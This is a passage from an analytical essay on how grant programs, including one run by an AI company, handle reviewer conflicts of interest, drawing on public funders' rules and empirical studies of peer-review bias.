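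ALMA awarded telescope time instead of money, and its reviewers were competing in the same round, so grant panels may work differently. But its experience shows why someone other than the reviewer should rule on conflicts. A busy reviewer might claim a weak conflict to avoid a tedious proposal, and a very scrupulous one might withdraw from work she could judge well. If many experts do this, the remaining reviewers will know less about the subject.

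These numbers are about finding conflicts, and it is harder to tell whether recusal leads to fairer decisions. When a reviewer leaves the room, the others know that she will return and may judge their own applications next year, and they may have a good idea of what she thinks. A proper test would compare the scores of similar applications with and without a connection to an absent panel member. Until funders run more such tests, the case for recusal rests mostly on the fairly strong common-sense argument that a reviewer outside the room at least cannot argue for her friend or give him a high score.

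Breaches happen even under strict rules. In a reminder to all its reviewers, NIH referred to "various breaches of review integrity", including reviewers who had shared confidential information. It restated the rules and told reviewers to report problems to its officials immediately and in strict confidence. NIH did not name the people responsible for the breaches, so the reminder is better evidence of which kinds of misconduct worry the agency than of how often they occur or how severely it punishes them.

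Outsiders depend heavily on assurances about conflicts of interest when a funder keeps its reviewers secret, as the European Union does for defence research. The European Commission normally publishes lists of the outside experts it pays to evaluate proposals, but the law that created the European Defence Fund exempts that fund. In December 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how it prevented conflicts of interest among the fund's experts. The Commission answered that experts agreed to its code of conduct in their contracts and signed a declaration for each proposal.

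The European Ombudsman then opened an inquiry, and her team inspected the Commission's confidential file. She reports that about 300 people had offered to serve as experts and that 52 of them, or 17 per cent, had indicated an actual or potential conflict in a preliminary survey. This suggests that conflicts are common where much of the expertise lies in an industry that also seeks the funding. It is not evidence that any of the 52 evaluated a proposal improperly, since the survey exists to identify such people early. The other 248 or so may have had no conflicts or may not have recognised them, and because the names were secret, only the Commission and the Ombudsman could check.

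### The funder's own interests

Each of these systems relies on officials who have no financial reason to prefer one result to another. An NSF program officer who replaces a conflicted reviewer earns the same salary whatever the study finds, as do the ethics officials who consider a waiver and the managers who approve the grant.

Public funders have their own interests. An agency may want results that please the politicians who control its budget, and a program officer may become attached to a line of research she has supported for years. The limits on federal employees at NIH and on EU staff at the ERC help reduce the influence of these interests. But a damaging result does not normally reduce an agency's revenue.

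NSF can let its own staff review proposals without creating a donor conflict because they hold no shares in the agency. Their reviews may still be hurried or narrow.

British public bodies also have a legal duty that private donors may not share. *Peer reviews*, the guidelines of STFC, another UKRI council, explains that under common law, members of public bodies should not take part in decisions in which they or their families have a direct financial interest, if this would create a real danger or perception of bias. The duty applies to individual members, on the assumption that the body can still make a disinterested decision without them.

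## How those rules apply to a reviewer employed by the donor

Public funders deal with most conflicts of interest by giving the proposal to another reviewer. This works less well inside a company, where the other reviewer usually has the same employer. Ruth, an invented safety researcher, works for an AI company, owns some of its shares and scores applications to its grant program. The table shows how the rules of NIH, NSF, the ERC and UKRI would treat her if she reviewed five different proposals for them, and whether her own company could solve the problem by giving each one to a colleague.

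| Proposal | Kind of conflict | Would the rules bar Ruth? | Could a colleague take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a recent co-author | Applicant | Yes | Yes |
| From someone the company wants to hire | Both | Probably | Only one with no interest in hiring him |
| To test the company's model for dangerous abilities | Donor | Yes, though NIH would need its general rule on bias | No |
| From a firm the company pays for evaluations | Both | Often, if officials so decide | Partly |
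| Containing an idea Ruth's team is pursuing | Mainly donor | Sometimes | Partly |

### Five proposals

One applicant published a paper with Ruth 14 months ago. NIH, NSF and the ERC would bar her from reviewing his proposal. UKRI's general guidance leaves more to her judgement, but its arts and humanities council treats joint authors as conflicted for five years, according to UKRI's *Conflicts of interest for peer reviewer*. Ruth would have the same conflict if she worked for a university, and her company can resolve it by assigning a colleague who has not worked with him, though that may be difficult if half her team co-authored the paper.

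The company is trying to hire another applicant, and Ruth has interviewed him. Funders' rules about jobs mostly address a reviewer who hopes to work at the applicant's university, whereas this applicant may come to work for the reviewer's employer. Broader wording probably covers her. NSF lists anyone with whom a panel member seeks a "business, contractual, or other financial relationship". NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012) excluded reviewers who were negotiating a collaboration with an applicant, which would apply to Ruth if the applicant were going to join her team.

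Ruth might score the applicant too generously to win his goodwill, or too harshly because a two-year grant would give him a reason to turn down the job. A colleague who wants to hire him would have the same problem.

A third applicant wants to test whether the company's newest model could help someone build a biological weapon. NSF would bar Ruth because her employer has a financial interest in the outcome, and her shares in the company would be a second reason. UKRI also excludes people who own shares in a company named in an application. If the European Commission agreed that she could benefit from this proposal's rejection, it would go further and bar her from reviewing any proposal competing for the same money.

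Rejecting the proposal would spare the company the risk of a bad result, and that is a benefit even if the result would have been good. Ruth could object that nobody knows what the test will find, and that a good result might raise the share price. Her objection is fair under a rule like the one NIH applied to federal employees on its panels, who had to step aside if a decision would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their finances.

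The reviewer's shares in the donor may matter less than they seem to. Suppose she owns $500,000 of them, and a study has a one in 100 chance of finding something bad enough to lower the price by 2 per cent. She would lose $10,000 if that happened, so funding the study costs her $100 on average, which gives her little reason to reject it. Her relationships at work probably matter more, and selling her shares would not change them. If the study finds a serious problem, colleagues she regularly eats lunch with may have to delay a product, and they may know that she approved the study.

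The fourth proposal comes from a small firm that the company pays to evaluate its models. Commission staff decide whether to exclude an evaluator who has had a contract or business collaboration with an applicant in the past three years. UKRI excludes reviewers whose organisation has a significant collaboration connected with the application, if their participation would look like a conflict. NSF says that a business relationship with an organisation involved in a proposal may disqualify a reviewer. NIH's income limit would not cover this tie because it applies to money that the applicant pays the reviewer, and here the company pays the applicant.

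These rules are easiest to apply if Ruth manages the contract herself. If another department manages it, officials would have to decide whether the company's relationship with the firm counts as hers. A colleague who has never dealt with the firm would be less loyal to it, but the company would still want its supplier to stay in business. A firm that depends on one company for both contracts and grants has two reasons to avoid upsetting it.

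In the last case, the applicant describes an unpublished idea Ruth's team has been pursuing for months. She might mark it down to slow a competitor, or up because she knows it works. The ERC could exclude her as a scientific rival, and UKRI bars reviewers who stand to gain professionally from a particular outcome. UKRI's arts and humanities council also excludes anyone who has applied in the same round or will apply for funding within six months, but that rule wouldn't exclude Ruth because her team doesn't need a grant. NIH and NSF do not list rivalry as a conflict, so they might let her review.

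All four would expect Ruth to keep the applicant's idea confidential, and NSF expressly forbids her to use it. But she cannot forget it, and if her team publishes similar work first, the applicant may suspect theft, which Ruth will find hard to disprove. Her company could protect them both by sending her a short summary before the full proposal and having each team write down its current projects before applications arrive.

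### Rules that look only at applicants

A company that copied a typical list of conflicts of interest would catch a reviewer who is an applicant's co-author, but could easily miss one whose employer's model the applicant wants to test. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, applies its *Conflicts of interest policy* to its own staff as well as outside reviewers, which is a good feature for a company to copy. But Wellcome asks them about their ties to the people and organisations that apply, so Ruth could truthfully answer that she had never met the applicant who wanted to test her employer's model.

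A company could add a question about whether the results might help or hurt the company. But in a program on testing advanced models, its employees would have to answer yes for most proposals. Applying the public funders' usual remedy would then leave almost no reviewers, so the company needs other remedies for donor conflicts.

### Disclosure

The company could let Ruth score the proposals as long as she disclosed her conflicts. The charitable Long-Term Future Fund once proposed to rely mainly on disclosure. Habryka's *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund* required members to stay out of a decision only if the applicant was a close relative or had been a romantic or sexual partner within the past year. It supplemented a narrower policy on direct financial or professional ties to applicants.

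The rules called for disclosure but not recusal when a reviewer was a close friend of the applicant, worked with them on a project that took more than 50 hours or had at least $10,000 at stake, or was considering them for an unrelated job. Ruth could therefore have voted on the proposals from her co-author and the potential recruit. Competing with an applicant's organisation only made disclosure more advisable. Habryka, a member of the fund, explained that it expected to make many grants to people its members already knew, and would compensate by being very open about these ties.

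Disclosure takes little effort, and it lets donors and other researchers judge whether a grant looks suspicious. But the fund did not publish its rejections, so it planned no conflict statements about them. That would be a serious gap in a company program, because much of the worry is about the company rejecting proposals from its critics. Disclosure would also reveal little about Ruth's main conflict, since everyone already knows who employs her.

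A company could disclose something more useful, such as how many proposals to test its own models it received and how many it funded. If it funded three of 40 such proposals but 30 of 100 others, people could fairly ask why. The company might have a good reason for the difference, but it would have to explain it.

Public disclosure also reduces privacy. Several people who commented on the fund's draft worried that publishing details of past relationships could embarrass applicants or discourage them from applying. One suggested a system like the Australian public service's, in which people report a possible conflict to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a record. This protects privacy, but outsiders then have to trust the manager.

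### Recusal, and the knowledge it may waste

ARIA, the British public funder, relies more heavily on recusal. Its June 2024 rules require all reviewers to be free of conflicts and to work at arm's length from the programme director. At least three experts, at least two of them from outside the agency, assess each full proposal along with the director. If one of them has a conflict, ARIA can add another reviewer.

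The same standard applies to the programme director, who has most of the power. A director with a real or perceived conflict of interest cannot see the proposal, and another programme director leads its evaluation. Directors must also justify their choices at a formal meeting before ARIA's chief executive approves the awards. If a company required only its outside reviewers to be free of conflicts, an employee with a conflict could still overrule them all.

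If Ruth's company adopted the same rules, it could handle her co-author's proposal this way, but review of the proposal to test the company's model would pass from Ruth to another employee who also owns shares in the company.

Habryka argued that recusal can also lead to worse decisions. On a small fund, he wrote, often only one or two members understand a project well enough to assess it, and they are also the most likely to know the applicant. All the members worked part-time and could not spend more than about an hour together on each grant. If the best-informed member withdrew, the others might reject an excellent project because nobody was left to argue for it. Or they might vote for it only because they trusted her opinion.

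He also thought strict recusal would punish researchers for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know promising projects. When a member had a weaker conflict, he preferred to get more references and outside opinions and still give her vote some weight. Another participant pointed out that chief executives routinely make decisions about close colleagues, sometimes including whether to fire them, and that many do it well.

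Critics replied that a recused member could still share what she knew while other members investigated the grant and voted. One of them argued that this would force the other members to look at the project more carefully, which was what Habryka wanted. Other critics suggested spending more on evaluation, or recruiting members with fewer social ties to applicants. The objection that the voting members would simply take the recused member's word is a good one if they have an hour and no expertise, but much weaker if they can spend a day on the proposal and call two independent specialists.

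The fund later moved towards its critics' position with an interim internal policy that made recusal from discussion and voting the default. Other members could still ask the recused person for information. If nobody else could judge a proposal, the fund would try to send it to another good grantmaker. It would accept an evaluation from someone with a conflict of interest if the alternative was no evaluation or a much worse one, but its leaders would discuss the case first.

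This seems the right compromise for applicant conflicts. A large AI company has less excuse than a small charity for relying on one person, because it employs many researchers and can afford outside help. Someone other than Ruth should decide whether she is indispensable. If the company cannot find another expert, it can follow NIH's procedure, in which a senior official had to approve an exception in advance after reading a full written explanation.

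Habryka's argument also fits donor conflicts less well. He feared that recusal would silence a project's best-informed supporter, but a company employee may be the best-informed opponent of a project that could embarrass her employer. Removing her would make the project more likely to win funding. The argument still applies if she has a good technical reason to oppose the project, so the panel needs a way to hear that reason without giving her a vote.

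### An independent majority

The company could keep Ruth on the panel but make sure outsiders outnumber her. If it applied NIH's one-quarter limit on federal employees to its own staff, Ruth would be the only company employee on a panel of four. She could not approve a weak project by herself, and the outsiders could challenge her technical claims.

Even then, she could strongly influence an average score. Suppose the outsiders give a proposal 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. If Ruth gives it 8, the average is 7.75, but if she gives it 4, the average falls to 6.75, and the applicant could easily lose the grant. The panel could reduce her influence by using the median, the midpoint of the ranked scores. Her 4 would then lower the result only from 8 to 7.5.

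Outside reviewers can cost less than 1 per cent of a grant fund. If three reviewers each spent two hours on each of 100 shortlisted proposals, they would work 600 hours. At $150 an hour, this would cost $90,000 out of a $10 million fund.

It may be harder to find outsiders who are independent in practice. AI safety is a small field, and many of the best candidates have probably worked for a developer or accepted its grants, or hope to in future. A company could look for people in neighbouring fields such as computer security or psychology, though they would know less about AI models.

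### Advice without a vote

Ruth could also give the panel facts without scoring proposals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has a similar arrangement on its advisory committees. A 1997 law requires each committee to include an industry member, and these members do not vote, according to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*. MedTech Dive reported that they share their views but don't usually lead the discussion.

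In 2025 the FDA decided to stop appointing company employees as official members of its advisory committees, except where the law required it or in rare circumstances. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, thought their membership looked too "cozy". Company employees could still attend meetings and present their views, so the committees could still draw on their knowledge.

On a grant panel, Ruth could answer questions such as whether the applicant would have enough access to the model, or whether a technique still works on current systems. The panel would then decide whether to fund the project. This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of a company expert and removes her direct control over scores.

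But Ruth could still get a proposal rejected by making a factual claim that nobody else could check. The panel should ask for her answers in writing and let the applicant respond before it scores the proposal. If Ruth says that her team tried the method and failed, the applicant may be able to explain how the proposed version differs. This would add perhaps a week, and the company might have to reveal something about unpublished work. If the company was unwilling, the panel could give Ruth's claim less weight.

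These written answers would not solve the problem of the unpublished idea, because Ruth would still have to know something about the proposal. The panel could often ask her a narrow question instead of showing her the whole document, but sometimes even the question would reveal the idea.

### A donor that sees only the winners

The company can avoid nearly all these conflicts by staying out of the review. NSF and Amazon, which also develops AI models, used this arrangement for a joint program on fairness in AI. In its call for proposals, NSF (2021) planned 10 to 12 grants of $600,000 to $1 million each, partly funded by Amazon. NSF ran the review, and Amazon could neither take part nor observe. Amazon would receive summary figures, such as the number of submissions and how many fell into each rating category, but not the proposals. NSF would then give Amazon selected information about the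 winning projects so that it could make its own awards.

If Ruth worked for Amazon, she could not have scored any of the five proposals or read the losing applicants' ideas. But reviewers also could not have asked her whether a project would repeat unpublished company work. Losing that help mattered less to NSF than it would to most funders, because NSF already knew how to find experts in many fields. A company might also give less money if it has no say in the awards, although Amazon was willing to contribute on these terms.

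Some critics objected to the program even though Amazon took no part in the review. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported that critics of an earlier call saw it as part of a campaign by leading AI companies to influence the debate about fairness. The 2021 call gave this concern some support by stating that funded projects would help AI systems gain broader acceptance, which is in the commercial interest of a company that sells them. A researcher who wanted to show that some systems should not be used at all might have felt less welcome. But the call left room for unwelcome findings, since NSF also invited work on the theoretical limits of fairness and on detecting bias.

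NSF has let at least one corporate partner review proposals. In a program on processor design with the chipmaker Intel, NSF and Intel each had a panel review the proposals. Intel also received a free licence to inventions from the research and could send its own researchers to work on the projects. This arrangement makes sense for engineering that Intel hoped to use, and its staff were well placed to judge whether an idea would work in a real chip. It would be a poor model for a program that tests whether the donor's products are dangerous.

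### Drawing lots

A lottery would reduce the influence of small differences in reviewers' scores. Reviewers would decide which proposals were good enough to fund, and the program would draw the winners at random from those. If 30 proposals pass and there is money for 15, each has a 50 per cent chance. Ruth could no longer deny an applicant a grant by moving the proposal from 14th place to 16th. She would have to argue that it was not good enough to enter the draw, which is harder if the other reviewers like it.

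The drawback of the lottery is that an outstanding proposal has no better chance than one that barely passed. The program could fund the best five directly and draw the other ten winners from the remaining 25, giving each of those a 40 per cent chance. But Ruth would then regain some influence over which proposals finished in the top five.

A lottery also doesn't protect applicants whom reviewers reject before the draw. If company employees decide which proposals are good enough to enter, they can exclude every study that might embarrass the company, even if the draw itself is fair. Outside reviewers should therefore make that first decision, and the program should publish how many proposals entered the draw.

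## What studies of grant review show about reviewers close to the work

A company needs some idea of how Ruth is likely to be biased before it uses recusal, outside reviewers or a lottery to limit her influence. She might favour a proposal that resembles her own research because she believes in the approach, or mark it down because she knows where the approach usually fails. Researchers have found both reactions among scientists who review grants and papers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and neuroscience, and none of the main studies covered reviewers whose employer funded the grants and had a product at stake.

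### Three kinds of closeness

Suppose Ruth studies deception by AI models by looking for signs of it in their internal workings. An applicant who interviews people misled by chatbots is close to her only in topic. Another applicant, who examines models' internal workings to find out what they know about viruses, is close to her only in method. A friend from graduate school who works on computer chips is close to her only personally.

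These ties overlap. People who share a method often train in the same laboratories, write papers together and become friends, so it is hard to tell why one of them liked another's proposal. Funders' conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with personal ties. But the studies suggest that reviewers are harsher on topics they know well, and kinder to people they know and to researchers who agree with them about which questions and methods are sound.

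### Better informed and more biased

A reviewer who supports a proposal close to her own work may have recognised a good idea or may simply want her field to get the money. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li separated these two explanations at NIH and concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

Li needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for NIH's large research grants have often nearly finished the work they propose, so they tend to publish it even if NIH turns them down. She took almost 100,000 applications, matched their titles with papers that the same applicants published soon after the review, and counted how often other scientists cited those papers. An earlier draft of her paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains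 the method in detail.

In Li's model, a reviewer recommends a proposal if she expects its quality to be above some bar. She benefits personally when proposals close to her own work are funded, so she lowers the bar for them by the size of that benefit. If the bar is 70 out of 100 and the benefit is worth 5 points, she would recommend a proposal in her own area that she expected to score only 66. This bias helps applicants in her area whether their work is good or bad. Expertise helps the strong applicants and hurts the weak ones, because it lets her judge quality more accurately.

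Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. To separate the two, she used the difference between permanent members of NIH committees, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who come in as needed. Both groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence.

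Suppose two permanent committee members had cited Anna's work and two temporary members had cited Ben's. The two applicants are probably about equally good, so if people like Anna win more often, it is likely because the reviewers close to their work had more influence. In a 2013 draft, Li found that each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) gives the published figure as 2.2 per cent. At the published rate, if Ben had a 20 per cent chance, Anna's would be about 20.9 per cent.

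That advantage is small, but Ben had close reviewers too. Li measured the benefit of being close to more influential members rather than less influential ones. Having a close reviewer rather than none could matter more.

The benefits of reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. If NIH excluded closely linked reviewers, the average quality of the research it funds would fall by about 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In her published summary, Li describes the benefits of expertise as "weakly" dominating the costs of bias, which in economics usually means that the benefits are at least as large as the costs. Her result therefore does not show a large advantage for insiders.

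Her measure of quality also has limits, because citations reflect the attention of other scientists, some of whom belong to the same circle as the reviewers. An idea that the whole field wrongly ignored would look like a poor one. Scores also can't show who decided not to apply. Li raised this problem herself in an interview with Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*. She imagined a researcher who expects NIH to be biased against her field and wonders whether a good application is worth the effort.

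### Harsher on familiar topics

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite result from an experiment with an American medical school that was running a grant competition on diseases of the hormone system. The competition drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author, and the school recruited 142 of its own researchers to evaluate them. Some had published on these diseases, some had only written papers with people who had, and some had no link to the subject.

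Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator, which gave them 2,130 scores to analyse. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was evaluating them, and applicants did not know who was judging their work. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. To measure closeness, the researchers compared standard medical keywords for each proposal with those attached to the evaluator's own papers. Some of these keywords describe methods, so the comparison mainly, but not only, measured shared topic.

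The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, a meaningful difference when the average score was 5.7. The estimated gap was 1.10 points in one analysis and 0.86 in the strictest, which adjusted for differences between proposals and for some evaluators being tougher in general. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluators' scores, the average proposal moved almost 32 places.

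Boudreau and colleagues think that experts are harsher because they notice more of a proposal's flaws. A cardiologist may like the idea of a new thyroid test that a thyroid specialist knows depends on three unreliable measurements. The researchers also looked for signs that rivalry explained the low scores and found none. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to an evaluator's own work, without a sudden drop for those most likely to compete with it. Close evaluators were no harder than distant ones on especially novel proposals, and senior and junior evaluators behaved much alike.

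These are good tests, but the competition gave evaluators little reason to feel threatened. On average, they had published about ten times as many papers as the applicants, and the first stage offered winners only $2,500 each, plus a better chance at a later grant. A reviewer competing with an equal for a large contract might behave worse.

The same experiment also found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of that difference came from low scores for the most novel fifth, and a little novelty helped. The researchers assigned evaluators at random but could not do the same with novelty, so some of the highly novel proposals may really have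 been worse.

A more recent trial also suggests that specialists find faults others miss. Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025) took 400 reviews of medical evidence submitted to three journals and randomly chose half for an additional reviewer, a librarian with expertise in literature searches. Editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject the papers in this group after the first round. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments on peer review, including this one, and argues that changing who evaluates the work affects the outcome more than most other changes journals and funders have tried.

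Rethlefsen and colleagues concluded that the librarians had not measurably improved the papers, because the revised versions reported their searches about equally well in both groups. Boudreau disagrees because the librarians may have led editors to reject the weakest papers before anyone could revise them. He is probably right that the rejections matter more. But any extra reviewer might have found more faults, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the librarians' expertise.

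### Why close reviewers can help or hurt

Li measured closeness by citations, and Boudreau measured it by matching keywords. A reviewer who has cited an applicant may admire the applicant's methods or know the applicant personally, while matching keywords mainly show that two people work on the same subject. So Li's reviewers may have favoured people from their own school of thought, and Boudreau's may have been finding faults in proposals on a topic they knew well.

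NIH reviewers also knew the applicants' names, and a reviewer may give a scientist she respects the benefit of the doubt over a weak section. Boudreau and colleagues note this difference, along with the open discussion at NIH meetings.

Discussion gives a reviewer who is close to the work more power. At NIH, up to three committee members first read and score each application. If it passes this first screening, they present their opinions to the committee, and then everyone votes. A specialist who wants the proposal funded can explain away an apparent weakness to 30 people who know less about it than she does. In Boudreau's experiment, reviewers could only submit their own scores and had no chance to argue for a proposal.

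Rivalry would lead reviewers to score work close to their own lower, and it may grow stronger when more is at stake. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe an experiment by Balietti and colleagues (2016) in which greater competition made people's reviews of one another's creative work more self-serving. NIH reviewers often compete with applicants for the same money, but Li found that closeness helped applicants overall. Either rivalry was fairly weak at NIH, or loyalty to the field outweighed it.

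### Personal ties, even after recusal

Funders almost never release reviewers' scores. In the 1990s, the Swedish Medical Research Council refused to show its scores to two Swedish scientists, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold. They appealed, and obtained the scores after a court ruled that these were public documents. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) analyses the scores of all 114 people who applied for 20 fellowships in 1995.

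Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for scientific competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, than applicants of the same sex with similar publication records. This was about 9 per cent of the average score. To make up for it, an applicant without such a tie would have needed roughly three more papers in *Nature* or *Science*. (The study is better known for finding that men had an advantage of almost the same size over women.)

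The council's rules barred the committee member with the tie from scoring the applicant, so the extra points came from the other members. This is one of the few direct tests of whether recusal produces fair scores, and recusal apparently did not produce them in this case.

The result is somewhat uncertain because only about 14 of the 114 applicants had a tie to a committee member. The best estimate is that a tie was worth 67 points on Wennerås and Wold's scale of publication impact, but the advantage could have been as small as 29 points or as large as 105. Wennerås and Wold found that applicants with ties had published more on average, and they adjusted for this. However, the committee may also have known about real strengths that did not appear in the publication records.

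Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated the analysis with later applicants to the same council and found that a tie to a reviewer raised scores by about 15 per cent. In *Correction to: Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2020), they acknowledged that they had misread part of their statistics and overestimated gender inequality. The correction doesn't mention the bonus for personal ties, so that finding may well stand, but it deserves less confidence than before. Teplitskiy and colleagues also cite a study of Korean grants, in which reviewers slightly favoured applicants from their own present or past institutions, and one of Italian academic promotions, in which evaluators favoured colleagues and former co-authors.

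A much larger study comes from Switzerland, where applicants could suggest some of their own reviewers. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* covers 38,250 reports for the Swiss National Science Foundation, with scores from 1 to 6. Reviewers nominated by applicants gave scores 0.53 points higher than reviewers chosen by the foundation. The gap changed little after adjustment for other differences, according to an earlier version, *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications*.

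Applicants may have nominated friends, people who shared their views, or people who understood the work, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. Still, half a point is a large advantage to gain from choosing one's own reviewer. Company programs do not usually ask applicants to nominate reviewers, but something similar could happen if Ruth encouraged a researcher to apply and then scored the proposal.

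### Schools of thought

Reviewers can favour a stranger's proposal because it fits their view of how to do science. Travis and Collins (1991) observed this in committees that awarded British research grants. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a committee member who read favourable reports on a physics proposal, complained that their writers all "belonged to a mutual admiration society" and asked for more reports from elsewhere.

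Some reviewers notice that they favour work close to their own interests. The sociologist Michèle Lamont, for a 2009 book, interviewed a panellist who had liked a proposal about food partly because it matched the panellist's own life and interests. The panellist worried that "excellence is in some ways ... what looks most like you".

Reviewers' preference for their own school of thought could affect the direction of research more than favouritism towards friends does. If reviewers in every field favour their friends, some grants go to the wrong people, but every field still gets some money. When most reviewers belong to one school, they can leave a rival approach with little or no funding, even if none of them favours a friend.

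Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to separate this effect from nepotism and differences of taste by studying 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers only whether a paper is scientifically valid, so they have little reason to reward work for being exciting or important. It has no limit on space and accepts about 70 per cent of submissions, so reviewers also gain little by helping a friend beat a competitor.

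The researchers built a network of who had published with whom. A reviewer was one step from a paper if she had ever published with any of its authors, two steps if she had only published with one of their co-authors, and at least three steps otherwise. Reviewers gave an extra 0.11 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were, so reviewers one step away scored papers about 0.22 points higher than those at least three steps away.

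Reviewers two steps away from the authors in the co-authorship network had never published with them and had little to gain from helping them, but still gave higher scores than more distant reviewers did. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that people near one another in the network tend to share scientific views, which explained the pattern better than nepotism did.

This is plausible, but some of those reviewers may have known the authors socially or hoped to work with them. The study also had no direct measure of quality, so it cannot show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. It does cast doubt on the idea that a funder can solve the problem by removing recent co-authors, since many of their replacements will belong to the same school of thought. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different professional networks.

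### What carries over to a company employee

Ruth probably has the advantage of expertise too. Reviewers close to the work were better at recognising good research in Li's study, and seem to have been better at finding faults in Boudreau's. If a company excluded all its experts from reviewing in a small field, the loss could be greater than Li's 3 per cent estimate for NIH, which would still have had many other biomedical scientists on its committees.

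Company reviewers probably favour their own school of thought too, and perhaps more strongly than NIH reviewers do. An NIH committee brings together scientists from many laboratories, so somebody may point out that a proposal's supporters all belong to one camp. Ruth's colleagues may share her methods and hear the same arguments every week. In Li's model, an unbiased committee knows when a reviewer is close to a proposal and ignores her advice if her bias is large enough. That protection disappears if every member shares the bias. A company panel is also likely to be much smaller than an NIH committee, so each biased score would count for more.

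It is harder to predict whether she would give a higher or lower score to a proposal that used her own method. Boudreau's result suggests that she might be stricter with it in a blind review without discussion. The other studies suggest that she would modestly favour it if she knew the applicants and discussed their proposals with colleagues. The second case seems more realistic for company reviewers, but the evidence is too limited for much confidence. She could also criticise the details severely and still prefer the general approach.

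Replacing Ruth with an outsider might not help the most original applicants. Boudreau's evaluators gave very novel proposals lower scores, however well the evaluators knew the topic. A program that wanted unusual ideas would need to explicitly ask its reviewers to look for them, or set aside some money for them. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, which gives some support to choosing by lottery among the proposals that pass.

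Personal ties are likely to matter in a company, as they did in Sweden, because employees who judge a proposal by a colleague's friend will still work with that colleague afterwards. Outside reviewers who rarely meet the colleague would have less reason to please them.

A company cannot use Li's finding that the benefits of reviewers' expertise outweighed the harm from their bias to defend its own reviewers against worries about donor conflicts. The reviewers she studied wanted more attention and money for their fields, but they did not work for a company whose sales the research might reduce. The harm from a donor conflict would also be hard to see in citations, because if Ruth rejected a study that would have found a dangerous flaw in her employer's model, and nobody else paid for it, there might be no paper to cite.

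Disclosure could make a developer-funded grant program look fairer without changing its decisions. In a survey experiment in *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023), a conflict of interest between a journal editor and an author affected how much people trusted the paper's finding, but the effect disappeared when the journal disclosed the conflict, even though the editor's decision was the same. The same study includes a computer model that suggests recusal may leave a less suitable editor in charge, a risk that worries defenders of company reviewers.

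No published study seems to compare a donor's employees with outside reviewers scoring the same grant proposals. A company could run such a study cheaply by having two employees and two outsiders independently score each of 100 proposals, half of which would test the company's own models. Employees might be stricter than outsiders on all the proposals, but it would be a warning sign if they were especially strict on those that would test their employer's models.

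A test of this size could detect a fairly large bias. After Boudreau and colleagues accounted for differences between proposals and between evaluators, individual scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If company reviewers' scores varied about as much, an extra gap of one point would be roughly three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. A gap of a third of a point would be too small to detect, but a borderline applicant could still lose the grant because of it.

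## How other industries chose the research they paid for

AI companies have not run that experiment, but companies in older industries have paid for outside research on their own products for decades. Lawsuits and published rules have revealed how some of them chose that research. The role of company people ranged from a veto over every project to none.

| Program | Who chose the projects | Could the company get around them? | Did a public body share the cost? |
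|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | A scientific director, advised by outside scientists | Yes, through projects that industry lawyers helped to choose | No |
| Center for Indoor Air Research | Outside scientists | Yes, through projects that tobacco executives reviewed | No |
| Philip Morris External Research Program | Outside scientists made recommendations | Yes, a company committee had the final say | No |
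| Health Effects Institute | A committee of scientists | No known route | Yes, about half |
| Fairness in AI | NSF | Not within the program | Yes, about half |
| Novartis at Berkeley | Three Berkeley professors and two Novartis employees | No known route | No, though Berkeley is a public university |

### The tobacco companies' two channels

American tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954, as evidence was growing that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and said it would pay for independent research into the question. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The US Department of Justice (2003), which sued the companies, says the industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, announced at the time that doctors and scientists independent of the industry would set the Council's research policy.

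The Council had a board of well-respected scientists who rated applications. Its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, described the system in his written testimony for the companies, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He decided which grants to make on the board's advice, and he had never worked for a tobacco company. The Council was paying him as a consultant when he testified, so he was not a neutral witness. But he had worked there for more than 20 years and had read its files on both successful and rejected applications, so his account of how it chose grants may well be accurate.

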